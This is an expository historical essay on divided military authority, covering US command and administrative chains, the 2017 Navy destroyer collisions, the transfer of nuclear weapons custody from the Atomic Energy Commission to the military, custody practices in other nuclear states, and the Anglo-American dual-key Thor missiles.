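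Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and most of the service chiefs opposed a stronger chairman. They argued that he might usurp civilian control and that a president should hear several military opinions, as Lord Roberts had argued about India in 1905. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 nevertheless made the chairman the principal military adviser and moved further functions from the services to the combatant commanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that the act essentially confirmed the chain of command set in 1958.

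The purpose of both reforms was unity of command. They separated command from administration only because the services had to give up control of operations before a joint commander could take it. None of the reformers proposed the separation as a way for the people who maintain the forces to restrain the people who use them.

### Who decides what for one destroyer

In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was based in Japan, in the area of the combatant commander for the Pacific. Suppose the commander wanted a ship to patrol near Singapore in August.

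The Pacific commander had the power to choose the McCain's mission. American doctrine calls this power *operational control*, which means authority to organise and employ forces, assign them tasks and set their objectives. *Joint Staff Organization*, an old Army course text, describes operational control as transferable to commanders at any level, so the Pacific commander did not have to direct the McCain from his headquarters in Hawaii. He could leave that to the admiral of the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific. If he had no destroyer to spare, he could not take one from the commander for Europe on his own authority, because only the Secretary of Defense can authorise a transfer.

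The Navy was responsible for almost everything that made the McCain fit to sail. It decided how many sailors the ship needed and which ones to assign. It planned and paid for repairs and arranged shipyard space. It set the standards for the crew's training, and its officers tested and certified the crew in areas such as seamanship. Authority over this kind of work is called *administrative control*. The combatant commander could direct exercises with the other services, but he relied on the Navy to tell him whether the crew could handle the ship.

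These powers are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because the McCain could not be on patrol and in a shipyard on the same day. A crew can do some training at sea, but not while fully occupied with a mission. Whoever controls a ship's calendar can therefore decide how much maintenance and training it gets without giving an order about either.

### Where the two chains cross

The U.S. Code gives combatant commanders some control over the departments' logistics. A commander may give "authoritative direction over all aspects of military operations, joint training, and logistics" as far as his missions require. He also coordinates and approves the administration and support those missions need, including control of equipment and training, and he may suspend any officer assigned to his command. The department secretaries are responsible for supporting the forces, subject to these powers.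 If a Navy supply officer disliked a mission and withheld fuel from the McCain, the combatant commander could order him to deliver it. Unlike the fuel service in the imaginary missile regiment, the Navy's suppliers have no veto once they receive a direct order.

In practice, commanders have had more control over supplies in a crisis or war than in peacetime. *Joint Staff Organization* describes a peacetime system in which the commander worked within the departments' policies and budgets. If he disagreed with a department, he had to raise the dispute with that department first, and could go to the Secretary of Defense, through the chairman, only if he got no timely answer. In a crisis or war, he could use the supplies and facilities of all the forces under him.

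Many officers also belong to both chains. Donley cites the general who commands the Fifth Air Force, an Air Force headquarters, and is also the joint commander of American forces in Japan. The admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet answers to the Navy for the condition of his ships and to the combatant commander for their use. Donley thinks such double appointments are usually an efficient way to connect the two chains. They also mean that the same officer may have to decide whether a ship is ready and explain to his superior why it is unavailable.

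The Secretary of Defense can overrule either chain, so the division gives little protection against a bad order from him or from the president. Its main purpose is specialisation. The services know what their ships and aircraft can do and what state they are in, while the combatant commanders know what they need for a war in their region. Donley observes that the commanders naturally want more forces and expect them to arrive ready. He says the Secretary ultimately decides how to share out resources and risks.

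Congress is the only participant that does not answer to the President, and it can restrain both chains through funding and legislation. Nevitt argues that Congress concentrates on the administrative chain and neglects the operational one, so the combatant commanders' influence has grown with little restraint. He also thinks the administrative side too often provides the wrong people and equipment. This is a drawback of specialisation, since the people who buy the weapons are not the people who will use them.

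### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, also based in Japan, collided with the merchant ship ACX Crystal, killing seven sailors. In August the McCain collided with another merchant ship off Singapore, killing ten. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned two years earlier about how the Navy was using its ships in Japan.

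GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017) reports that since 2006 the Navy had doubled the number of ships it based overseas, where they could reach a crisis quickly. In May 2015 GAO found that the schedules of the cruisers and destroyers in Japan contained no dedicated training periods. By June 2017, 37 per cent of these crews' warfare certifications, including those for seamanship, had expired, more than two-thirds of them at least five months earlier. The figure had been 7 per cent in January 2015, according to CNN (2017).

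The two destroyers were worse than average. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) reported that the Fitzgerald's certifications had lapsed in all ten areas and the McCain's in six. The Navy objected that these counts left out 12 lower-level qualifications, but declined to give CNN records of the ships' basic certifications.

The Navy kept sending crews in Japan to sea after their certificates had lapsed. A crew without a current certificate should presumably train before it sails again, but the certificates did not work as a veto. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) describes testimony to a House hearing that the ships were in high demand and had less and less time for training and maintenance. The auditors used the Navy's own data, which showed waivers for maintenance increasing along with the lapsed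 certificates, so the Navy could see that crews were falling behind.

Many ships with expired certificates had no collisions, so the lapses do not prove that poor training caused either collision. The Navy's own investigators did, however, find a decline in the skills that matter when two ships meet. Admiral Phil Davidson led the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which examined a decade of accidents. In a summary published by the U.S. 7th Fleet, Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, said its main finding was that pressure to meet operational demands had risen over a long period and commanders had come to rationalise declining standards in seamanship, watchkeeping and teamwork. Davidson wanted the Navy to build "firebreaks" into the way it prepares and uses ships to prevent standards from slipping in this way again.

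Operational demand was one cause, and mistakes by the chain responsible for readiness were another. In the early 2000s the Navy cut the size of its crews without adequate analysis, and by 2017 some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week. Repairs ran late on 107 of the 169 surface ships that the auditors examined for fiscal years 2011 to 2016, leaving those ships unable to train or operate for a total of 6,603 days. Because ships under repair cannot patrol, the delays probably added to the load on the ships still operating.

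### Two remedies that conflicted

Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, responded by creating a new headquarters, Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, to oversee the readiness of the ships in Japan. Defense Daily quotes him as saying that a gap in the organisation had allowed a culture "myopically focused on operations to the detriment of readiness". Davidson's team recommended making the group permanent to make assessments of readiness more independent.

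Richard Spencer, the civilian Secretary of the Navy, released the report of a second inquiry, the Strategic Readiness Review, in December 2017. Its members accepted that the lines of authority were ambiguous but thought a new group would make them more so. Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017) reports that they objected to "another headquarters staff" on top of those already sharing the work, and Defense Daily adds that they thought existing staffs could do it. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High Level Readiness Review* quotes their view that years of reorganisation within and above the Navy had created overlapping responsibilities and made it hard to hold anyone accountable.

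The two inquiries examined different weaknesses. If commanders in Japan were ignoring honest assessments because they wanted the ships at sea, an assessor who does not work for them would help. A new headquarters would add to the confusion, however, if nobody was sure who could keep a ship in port. The evidence from 2017 suggests that both problems existed, but the second seems more serious. Auditors had already reported the missing training time in 2015, so an independent assessor would mostly have repeated their warning, and could not have stopped a ship from sailing if a commander could waive the finding.

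The Strategic Readiness Review said that the Navy "will sometimes have to say no", and accepted that this would mean fewer ships around the world in the short term. Refusing is hard because a combatant commander notices at once when a destroyer is missing from his patrols, while the Navy may not see the damage from a skipped training period for years. The Secretary of Defense is responsible for both chains, but he cannot follow every ship's schedule.

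The Navy could stop its ships, even though service chiefs had been outside the operational chain of command since 1958. Richardson ordered an operational pause for all fleets worldwide after the McCain collision, by which time 17 sailors had died. The Navy also planned new schedules with dedicated training time for ships based overseas, but had not put them into effect when the auditors testified that September. The Defense Department had generally agreed with the 14 recommendations in the auditors' earlier reports on these problems, but had carried out only one.

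## Nuclear warheads kept by someone other than the forces that would fire them

The American services trained and equipped the forces that combatant commanders led, but for years after the Second World War they did not keep the country's nuclear weapons. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, built, owned and had legal custody of the bombs, so the Air Force would have had to get them from the Commission before using them. By 1961 the armed forces held about 90% of the weapons, and in 1967 the Commission gave up the rest. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) finds that presidents made this change in small steps, mostly in response to practical problems, rather than through a single decision.

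### Why civilians held the bombs

The Manhattan Project, which made the first bombs, was an army organisation. In 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board of its successor and run it from day to day. It instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the five civilian members of a new Atomic Energy Commission in charge of developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. A Military Liaison Committee represented the military. The president could direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

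*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top-secret report by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), gives the supporters' reasons for civilian control. They expected scientists to work more willingly for a civilian body and thought it would make a better impression abroad. They also believed that under the Constitution such a force belonged with civilians directly responsible to the president. Wellerstein adds that they feared military managers would start an arms race without thinking about it.

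Both the Commission and the armed forces answered to the president, so the Act divided authority only below him. The Commission could not refuse him a bomb, but its custody was meant to prevent anyone else from getting one without his order.

The stockpile was small at first. In April 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed President Truman on it, and Truman was shocked. The written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about 13. None of them were assembled, and the country had no competent team to assemble them.

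The design of these bombs made it easy to store their parts in two places. Each had a ball of high explosive that squeezed a core of plutonium or uranium until it detonated, and the core, called a capsule, could be inserted last. Without it, the explosives, detonators and casing could not produce a nuclear explosion, so a custodian could lock up a small piece of metal and let other people handle several tonnes of equipment. In some later designs, such as the Mark 5, the crew could insert the capsule in flight. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) studied the custody dispute for the Defense Department in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*. They consider the removable capsule the key to how the dispute ended, because it let presidents hand over the bomb in parts.

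### What the military asked for in 1948

Military officers had wanted custody of the bombs from the beginning, and they pressed harder for it in the spring of 1948, as tension rose over Berlin. General Kenneth Nichols ran the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint unit that handled atomic weapons for all the services. He drafted a memorandum that based the military case on unity of command. He wrote that the chain of authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight. He argued that if two authorities controlled the same function, someone might fail to act out of confusion about whose job it was, rather than ill will.

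Nichols also argued on practical grounds that planners needed to know the weapons' location and condition. He said crews needed to handle and repair the bombs and learn which small faults did not matter, or they would not trust the weapons in battle. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal added that a handover during an enemy attack would risk mistakes and delay.

Norris Bradbury, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. He said they needed constant inspection, preferably by people skilled enough to improve the design. Lilienthal objected more broadly, because he thought the bomb was a unique instrument with the widest political implications. He suspected that the officers were using a technical question to get answers to bigger ones, such as whether the president would use the bomb and against what.

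In late June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. Before hearing both sides of the custody dispute on 21 July, he told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one. Forrestal answered that nobody wished to take that decision away from him, and that the question was whether to rely on one agency to keep a weapon in working order for another to use. Two days after the hearing, Truman refused to give the military custody, citing public policy, the link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the world situation. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman said privately that the coming election had influenced him and that they could reconsider the matter afterwards.

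He may also have distrusted the services at the time. In May he had called in the Joint Chiefs and given each a written reprimand because Forrestal could not get them to follow his instructions. James Webb, the budget director, who was in the room, told Lilienthal that handing atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect.

The military's argument about speed was weak in 1948. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the general in charge of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, expected it to take up to five days before a single loaded bomber could take off and up to thirty before a full group could attack. Only two teams could assemble bombs, and each took 24 to 36 hours per bomb, so waiting a few hours for the Commission's signature would hardly have mattered. The argument about familiarity was much stronger. Wellerstein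 notes that even looking at a bomb casing required a clearance that involved a full FBI investigation, which made it hard for crews to practise.

### Casings in 1950, cores in 1953

The Commission kept custody of the bombs in 1948 but never built up enough staff to look after them itself. By 1950, it had 11 employees at a permanent storage site called Baker, alongside about 500 military personnel who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under the Commission's supervision. Bradbury's objection no longer applied, because the military had learned to do the work.

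In March 1950 the Commission itself proposed giving the armed forces the stockpile of casings, meaning everything except the cores. On 14 June Truman transferred 90 for training. The Korean War began eleven days later, and the Joint Chiefs, worried about Europe, asked to keep casings in Britain. The casings were heavy and slow to move, but a fast aircraft could bring the cores when needed. Wainstein and colleagues count 89 sets of casings in Britain by the end of July. Others went to Guam and aircraft carriers, and in 1952 Truman approved storing some in French Morocco without telling the French. The Commission kept the cores in the United States.

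At this stage separation still worked well. An officer who went mad on a British airfield could not have set off a nuclear explosion, and the bombers could be ready days sooner. But the arrangement also weakened the case for continuing it, because once the casings were abroad, the missing core seemed to be the only thing delaying the bombers.

Complete weapons followed in April 1951. The Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number, and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to agree when he met Dean on the afternoon of 6 April. Nine bombs went to Guam that summer. Truman assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, as his own representative. Dean had believed that the Commission remained responsible for a weapon even after the military received it, and that he would get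 a hearing before any transfer. He left the meeting thinking that the president would at least consult the Commission and the State Department before using one.

The transfer showed that the Commission's custody did little to constrain the president. If he could send bombs to a general without asking the Commission, it could not stop him and might not even know what he had done. Dean regarded the transfer as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve, according to a chronology that the Commission later prepared for the White House, attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

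Military custody was an exception until September 1952, when President Truman accepted that the Defense Department should have custody of all atomic weapons abroad, and of as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". Nobody defined that number. In June 1953 his successor, President Eisenhower, released enough cores to match the casings already deployed on Guam and aircraft carriers, where the United States needed no other government's consent. Releases for deployment in Britain, Morocco and West Germany followed the next year.

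The military did not always push for more custody. In 1951 the Commission joined in a proposal to send out cores to match the casings, but the Joint Chiefs turned it down as "untimely". Wainstein and colleagues say the Chiefs gave no explanation.

### The dispute over the largest bombs

By the end of 1954 the Joint Chiefs wanted atomic weapons on air bases across the United States as well as overseas. Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the Commission, suggested a compromise: moving the bombs to the bases but keeping them in civilian custody. The Commission agreed to give the Defense Department custody of them anyway, but resisted giving up hydrogen bombs. In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, would remain in the Commission's custody even on a military base or a ship.

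The Commission therefore sent small detachments of civilians to live on bases and watch over the capsules. These custodians kept the capsules in locked compartments or travelled with them, and nobody could put a capsule into a bomb unless a custodian was present and consented. The custodians depended on the military for transport, services and most of their communications, including any order from Washington to hand over the weapons.

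The Joint Chiefs complained within six months. Crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the bomb into the aircraft. If they loaded the bomb without it and the president then released the weapons, they had to take the bomb out again. If a base commander sent his aircraft away to save them from an attack, those carrying incomplete bombs had to land before they could strike. On ships, a spy could work out what was in the magazine from the presence of a civilian from the Commission, however good his cover story. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to Strauss in April 1956 that the arrangement served no real purpose, although he would not yet press to abolish it.

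Instead, the Commission let military officers act as its custodians, first on ships and in transport, then from February 1957 at every dispersed site. The commanding officer of a bomber base or warship now held the largest weapons for the Commission and answered directly to it for them. Wilson argued that an officer would obey restrictions on handling the weapons as faithfully as a civilian would.

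He was probably right about ordinary days. But a separate custodian is there to refuse a commander who wants a bomb he should not have, and under this arrangement the commander would have had to refuse himself. The Commission kept legal custody and the same share of the stockpile in official counts, but there was no longer a second person who could withhold the weapons.

### Release on a signed certificate

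The Commission still kept most of its bombs in its own stores, and the military worried about getting them out in time. In 1953 the Commission estimated that an order would take twelve minutes to travel from the president to a storage plant. The Defense Department thought the estimate assumed ideal conditions, because someone would have to reach many people at scattered sites during an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 confirmed these doubts, as there were delays in authorising the transfer and in telling people about it.

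Eisenhower then approved a system that could transfer warheads to the military without a decision from him. The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956) provided for the automatic transfer of every finished weapon in a "Defense Emergency". A major communist attack on American or allied forces overseas, an attack on the United States, or a high state of air-defence alert counted as an emergency. Seven senior commanders, whose commands ranged from Alaska to the eastern Atlantic, could declare one, and an eighth, the head of continental air defence, could start the transfer through his alerts. The president received a report once the transfer had begun.

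At the store, the local military commander filled in a one-page certificate with a secret code word and the name of whoever had declared the emergency. If the word matched the copy held by the Commission's custodian, the custodian had to release the weapons immediately. An air-defence alert required no code word, because the Defense Department thought code words would slow the warning down. Going by the document alone, a base commander who lied about an alert could have obtained every finished bomb in the store by signing the certificate. The custodian might have tried to confirm the alert by other means, but he would have been using the military's telephones to do so.

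The custodian now only checked a document, sometimes not very thoroughly, and no longer judged whether anyone ought to have the weapons. His custody still prevented theft and kept a junior officer from taking a bomb without a form. A commander who received a bomb was still not entitled to use it, except in defence against air attack, for which Eisenhower gave advance authority in 1956.

### From a thousand weapons to eighteen thousand

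According to Wellerstein, the United States had around 1,000 nuclear bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953 and about 18,000 nuclear weapons when he left in 1961. Wainstein and colleagues' yearly counts, which run to 1959, show who held them.

| Year | Commission | Defense Department | Commission's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 100% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 98% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 99% |
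| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 90% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 66% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 62% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 61% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 46% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 32% |

The Commission held more than three times as many weapons in 1959 as in 1953. Its share fell mainly because most of the new production went to the armed forces. A civilian agency could plausibly guard 13 bombs, or even a few hundred, in a handful of vaults. To keep separate custody of thousands on bases and ships around the world, it would have needed a large force of its own. Military demand added to the difficulty. In hearings before Congress in 1956 and 1957, General Gavin put the Army's requirement alone at 151,000 weapons.

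In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the special treatment of high-yield weapons and gave the Defense Department custody of all the weapons it had dispersed. According to the chronology that Belk forwarded in 1961, the Commission still had custody of less than 10 per cent of the stockpile. Belk read the chronology as a plea to keep custody, and he told Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that the Commission had chosen a "rather poor way" of making it.

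By 1966 the Commission itself saw no point in keeping custody of weapons. Under the latest plan it would keep 1,800, about 6 per cent of the total, all at storage sites that the Defense Department ran. Giving them up would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. The Commission continued to build weapons and check their quality, as its successors have done since.

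A similar problem arose at home with the National Guard, the part-time forces of the individual states. Guardsmen manned more than half of the air-defence missile units in the continental United States, but they could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads because they were not Defense Department employees. As late as January 1969, a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. A policy reprinted by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) solved the problem by giving custody to guardsmen who also had federal jobs as technicians. Taking a warhead from one of them would then count as force against the federal government. As with the base commanders of 1957, the government met the custody rule by having someone at the site work for a second employer.

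### Assertive and delegative control

Peter Feaver, who described the basic difficulty of nuclear command as the always/never dilemma, has the most developed theory of these changes. He distinguishes two ways civilians can manage a nuclear force. Under *assertive* control, which favours "never", they keep the weapons, or something essential to them, out of military hands and involve themselves closely in operations. Under *delegative* control, which favours "always", they give officers usable weapons and considerable freedom.

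Feaver's book on American custody, *Guarding the guardians*, places the origin of assertive control in 1945–47 and its first test in 1948–49. It describes 1950–52 as a breach, says control became delegative in 1953–58, and identifies a "resurgence of assertive control" from 1959 to 1962. Feaver explains such swings by two pressures. One is time-urgency, or how quickly a country would have to use its weapons before it lost them or lost the war, which favours delegation. The other is relations between civilians and officers, because civilians keep more control when they trust the military less. He also applied both pressures to new nuclear states in an *International Security* article in the early 1990s.

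The early steps fit reasonably well. In 1948 Truman distrusted the chiefs, and he could accept delay because the Soviet Union had no bomb with which to destroy the American stockpile. The Berlin crisis raised tension but did not change that. The Soviet test of August 1949 and the war in Korea made delay more dangerous, and the United States sent first the casings and then the cores abroad. Eisenhower, a former general, released far more weapons as Soviet bombers improved. Truman's 1951 decision was mixed, since he gave the military nine bombs but put one named general personally in charge of them.

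Time-urgency does not explain the decision of 1955. High-yield weapons had an important place in the bomber force's plans for the first hours of a war, so the military should have received them early, but it received them last. Eisenhower may have been making a concession to the Commission, which had opposed their transfer, or he may simply have worried more about an accident with a bigger bomb. Wellerstein leaves room for the first explanation, because he stresses both the strategic situation and how hard the Commission fought, which was very hard under Lilienthal and less so later.

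Custody is also a poor measure of control after 1959. Feaver dates the start of civilians' reassertion of control to that year, the same year Eisenhower gave the military custody of the last dispersed weapons. A revised transfer agreement of 1960 supports his dating. It took the power to release the Commission's remaining bombs away from individual commanders and required an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them. According to the Pentagon history, the Defense Department had won its battle for custody and "was soon to lose the war for control". President Kennedy's administration then tightened control in other ways, including coded locks, which let a president withhold the code from officers and so removed the need for civilian custodians at the weapons.

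Both of Feaver's pressures are hard to measure, and they can favor opposite outcomes, so a determined reader could make them fit most cases. They also leave out changes in weapon design. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core permanently inside the bomb, so a custodian could no longer keep it separately in a vault. Wellerstein warns against treating this change as an outside cause. He argues that if presidents had cared most about civilian custody, they could have had bombs designed to allow it.

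### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Other nuclear states have also given warheads to someone other than the missile crews, though seldom to anyone as independent as the early Commission.

In Russia, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence stores, services and transports nuclear warheads. It answers to the defence minister rather than to the rocket forces, the navy or the air force. Russia's long-range land and submarine missiles carry their warheads all the time, so the directorate's separate custody matters most for shorter-range weapons. Hans Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists believe that nearly all the warheads for these weapons are in storage. Russia would have to move them by road or rail before using them, and foreign satellites might see the movement.

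China has long kept most of its warheads in a complex in the Qinling mountains of central China. A special base of the Rocket Force runs the complex and would send warheads to the missile brigades in a crisis. The base and the brigades belong to the same service, and both answer to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party's leader commands the armed forces. The warheads are stored far from the missiles, but no second authority could refuse to release them.

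India's traditional system is the closest to the American one of 1950. By most accounts, the Department of Atomic Energy kept the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation kept the other parts of the warhead, and the armed forces had the missiles and aircraft. The prime minister, who heads the political council that alone can authorise use, would have had to bring these parts together. This arrangement reflected Indian politicians' long-standing reluctance to involve the army in nuclear policy, as Feaver's theory would predict. It also reflected India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which made a delay of hours more acceptable.

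In Pakistan, a single body, the Strategic Plans Division, has overseen the development, storage and security of nuclear weapons, while separate commands in the army, navy and air force operate the missiles and aircraft. The prime minister formally chairs the authority above the division, but a serving general has run it and the army dominates the system. This separation guards against theft, accident and a rebellious unit, but does little to protect civilians from the army. In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create a commander of a National Strategic Command, who is drawn from the army and appointed on the army chief's recommendation. The change appears to concentrate nuclear authority further in the army.

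### Submarines and sealed canisters

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that about 2,100 warheads, nearly all American or Russian, were on ballistic missiles at high alert in January 2025. SIPRI thought China might also now keep some warheads on its missiles in peacetime, after decades of keeping them in storage. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. Those missiles may not have warheads on them, but a silo is a fixed target, and an unarmed missile in it would be of little use if an attack came without warning.

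SIPRI was more tentative about India. It judged that India's newer missiles might be able to carry warheads in peacetime once they entered service, because they come in canisters. A canister is a sealed tube that protects a solid-fuelled missile from dust and damp and also serves as its launcher. The army can store the missile in it for years and drive it to a launch site at short notice. Fitting a warhead at the last minute could mean opening the tube in the field, which would lose much of the time the canister was meant to save. Fitting the warhead before the missile is sealed in avoids that delay, but the use of canisters does not prove that India does this. Analysts generally think Pakistan still keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, but its short-range missiles, meant for use against an Indian invasion, would create similar pressure to send warheads out early in a crisis.

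Separate custody is even harder to maintain on submarines. A missile submarine survives by staying hidden for weeks, and returning to port for its warheads would make it easiest to find when it was most needed. India announced the first deterrent patrol of its submarine *Arihant* in 2018, and China's missile submarines now patrol regularly. Outsiders cannot be sure that every patrol carries warheads, but a patrol without them would not deter an adversary who knew they were missing. Once the warheads are aboard, the captain and crew physically possess them, even if another agency formally owns them. India could send its scientists to sea with the weapons. The United States tried something similar with civilian custodians on its ships in 1955 and gave it up within about a year.

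## Two governments with one key each: the Thor missiles and the coded locks that followed

The Atomic Energy Commission's custodians had kept warheads from American officers. From 1958 the United States also needed custodians abroad, because it was supplying warheads for its allies' missiles and American law forbade foreign governments to possess American nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor missiles until 1963 under a dual-key system, in which a missile was supposed to launch only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key.

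Thor had a range of about 1,500 miles, enough to reach the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from America. It could carry a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed on the deployment in principle in March 1957. The Americans had proposed to man the sites themselves, which was awkward for the British government because its opponents already accused it of having no say over American nuclear forces in Britain. Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October*, a history drawn from both countries' archives, quotes a British request for a clause on missiles at American bases that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". A draft agreement of January 1958 set out the two keys for the first time. The final version, signed on 22 February, required a joint decision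 for any launch.

Macmillan had already told Parliament, in a speech quoted in Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, that the rockets would be British property with British crews. He said the Americans would have "negative control" (a veto) because their law required them to keep the warhead.

### A British missile with an American warhead

Britain did most of the daily work on Thor, and the United States provided most of what the missiles needed.

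| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The missile | The warhead |
| Money | £10 million for building the sites | All costs in dollars |
| People at a launch | Royal Air Force (RAF) crew and technicians | One Air Force authentication officer |
| Upkeep | Servicing and repair | Spare parts, manuals and training |
| Launch order | From the prime minister, through the Air Ministry and RAF Bomber Command | From the president, through Strategic Air Command and its 7th Air Division |

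Twenty RAF squadrons had three Thor missiles each, at four main airfields and sixteen smaller sites. The squadrons recorded every spare part they used, and a computer system ordered the replacement from the United States. An urgent part could arrive within 50 hours. The sites also had to convert British mains electricity to the American frequency.

In the early months this dependence was greater than Macmillan had suggested in his speech. *Operational Status of THORS* (Swihart, 1959), a State Department record of a briefing that May, describes RAF officers asking "who literally does what to what" with the warheads. They lacked up-to-date firing manuals and the latest American survey of their own sites, and they did not know exactly what their men had learned in training. Both air forces agreed that British crews, American personnel and the contractors could launch a Thor together, but that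 the British could not yet do it alone. Bomber Command declared the first missiles operational the next month.

The two launch orders travelled separately, so a forged or mistaken order from one government would not have been enough to launch a missile. But Bomber Command and the 7th Air Division had their headquarters at High Wycombe, west of London, so one Soviet warhead could have destroyed them together. Bomber Command arranged other routes for its own orders so that a subordinate headquarters could take over.

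### From the first key to the second

A launch took about 15 minutes and had five phases:

1. The British launch control officer turned his key to start the countdown, and the equipment checked itself and the targeting data.
2. The shelter rolled back and the missile rose to a vertical position.
3. Kerosene and liquid oxygen flowed into the tanks.
4. The missile switched to its own power supply.
5. The engine started.

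The American officer armed the warhead by turning his key from "Peace" to "War" after receiving and authenticating an order from his own government. Harrington Museum places this in the fourth phase, while a former launch officer who wrote to Twigge and Scott remembered it in the fifth. In both accounts, the missile was upright and full of fuel before the American had to act.

The crew could also pause the countdown about eight minutes before launch, when the missile was upright and empty, or about two minutes before launch, when it was fuelled. A fuelled missile could wait only about two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of its parts. It then needed six hours to recover.

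### Why the warheads went onto the missiles

Planners at first intended to keep the warheads in central stores and take them to the missiles in a crisis. They estimated that making Thor operational would take 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an American air base in Suffolk, 24 hours if they were at the four main bases, and 15 minutes if they were already on the missiles.

Even 24 hours may have been optimistic. An American general who had served in London told Swihart that British regulations did not allow nuclear warheads on the roads, so strictly speaking the missiles could hardly ever be operational. Another general said the RAF was trying to keep this from the prime minister.

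The main argument against separate storage was that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. That made warheads at Lakenheath useless and left no margin for those at the main bases. The Air Ministry wanted the warheads fitted, and an American senator, Stuart Symington, threatened to complain to Congress about Thor's readiness. Ministers worried for a while that lightning might set off a warhead, although their advisers thought the risk too remote to consider. Twigge and Scott date the decision to fit the warheads to May 1960, but the Pentagon's history appears to say that crews had fitted them in 1959. By late 1961 at least 65 per cent of the missiles were supposed to be 15 minutes from launch at any time.

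The American custodian could keep a warhead from the British crew while it was in a locked store, but once it was on the missile he had only a key. That May, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the Secretary of State that he could not see how this was exclusive American custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". He called the official interpretation strained and pointed out that the ally also had a firing key and could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

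The Defense Department replied that it had no practical alternative for Thor. With slower weapons, such as the Honest John battlefield rocket, the custodian could keep the plug that armed the warhead. According to the history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the department treated Thor differently because removing a vital part would take too long and might make the system less safe. The department argued that the American officer's "overriding control" of the launch amounted to full possession of the weapon. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that anyone else would have to use force to get the weapon, but it did not specify how much force.

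Anderson had the stronger argument about wording, because a key that can stop a launch is a veto, and each officer had one. But the law was meant to prevent an ally from using an American warhead on its own, and the second key could still prevent that if it worked.

### Two vetoes of different strength

The dual-key system failed at least once, in 1960. A retired RAF squadron leader told Twigge and Scott that a British launch control officer had accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault in all the missiles, and the problem appears to have gone by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Arming a warhead does not launch the missile, so the accident did not bring Britain close to firing one, but it showed that the American veto depended on a switch British officers could reach. Another former launch officer said that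 finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to identify its weaknesses rather than to use them.

The RAF had the missile, fuel, crew and site it needed to fire a Thor against American wishes, but it lacked one key, which the American officer normally kept in a safe. The warhead had no coded lock. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles. They call an American override virtually inconceivable. An American officer who wanted to fire without British consent could not have raised and fuelled the missile alone while an RAF crew stood by.

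In the long run the Americans had the stronger position, because Thor could not stay in service without their spare parts. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Britain that the United States would not support the missiles after October 1964. The missiles were also expensive and too vulnerable to survive a first strike, so the British government stood down the last squadrons in the summer of 1963.

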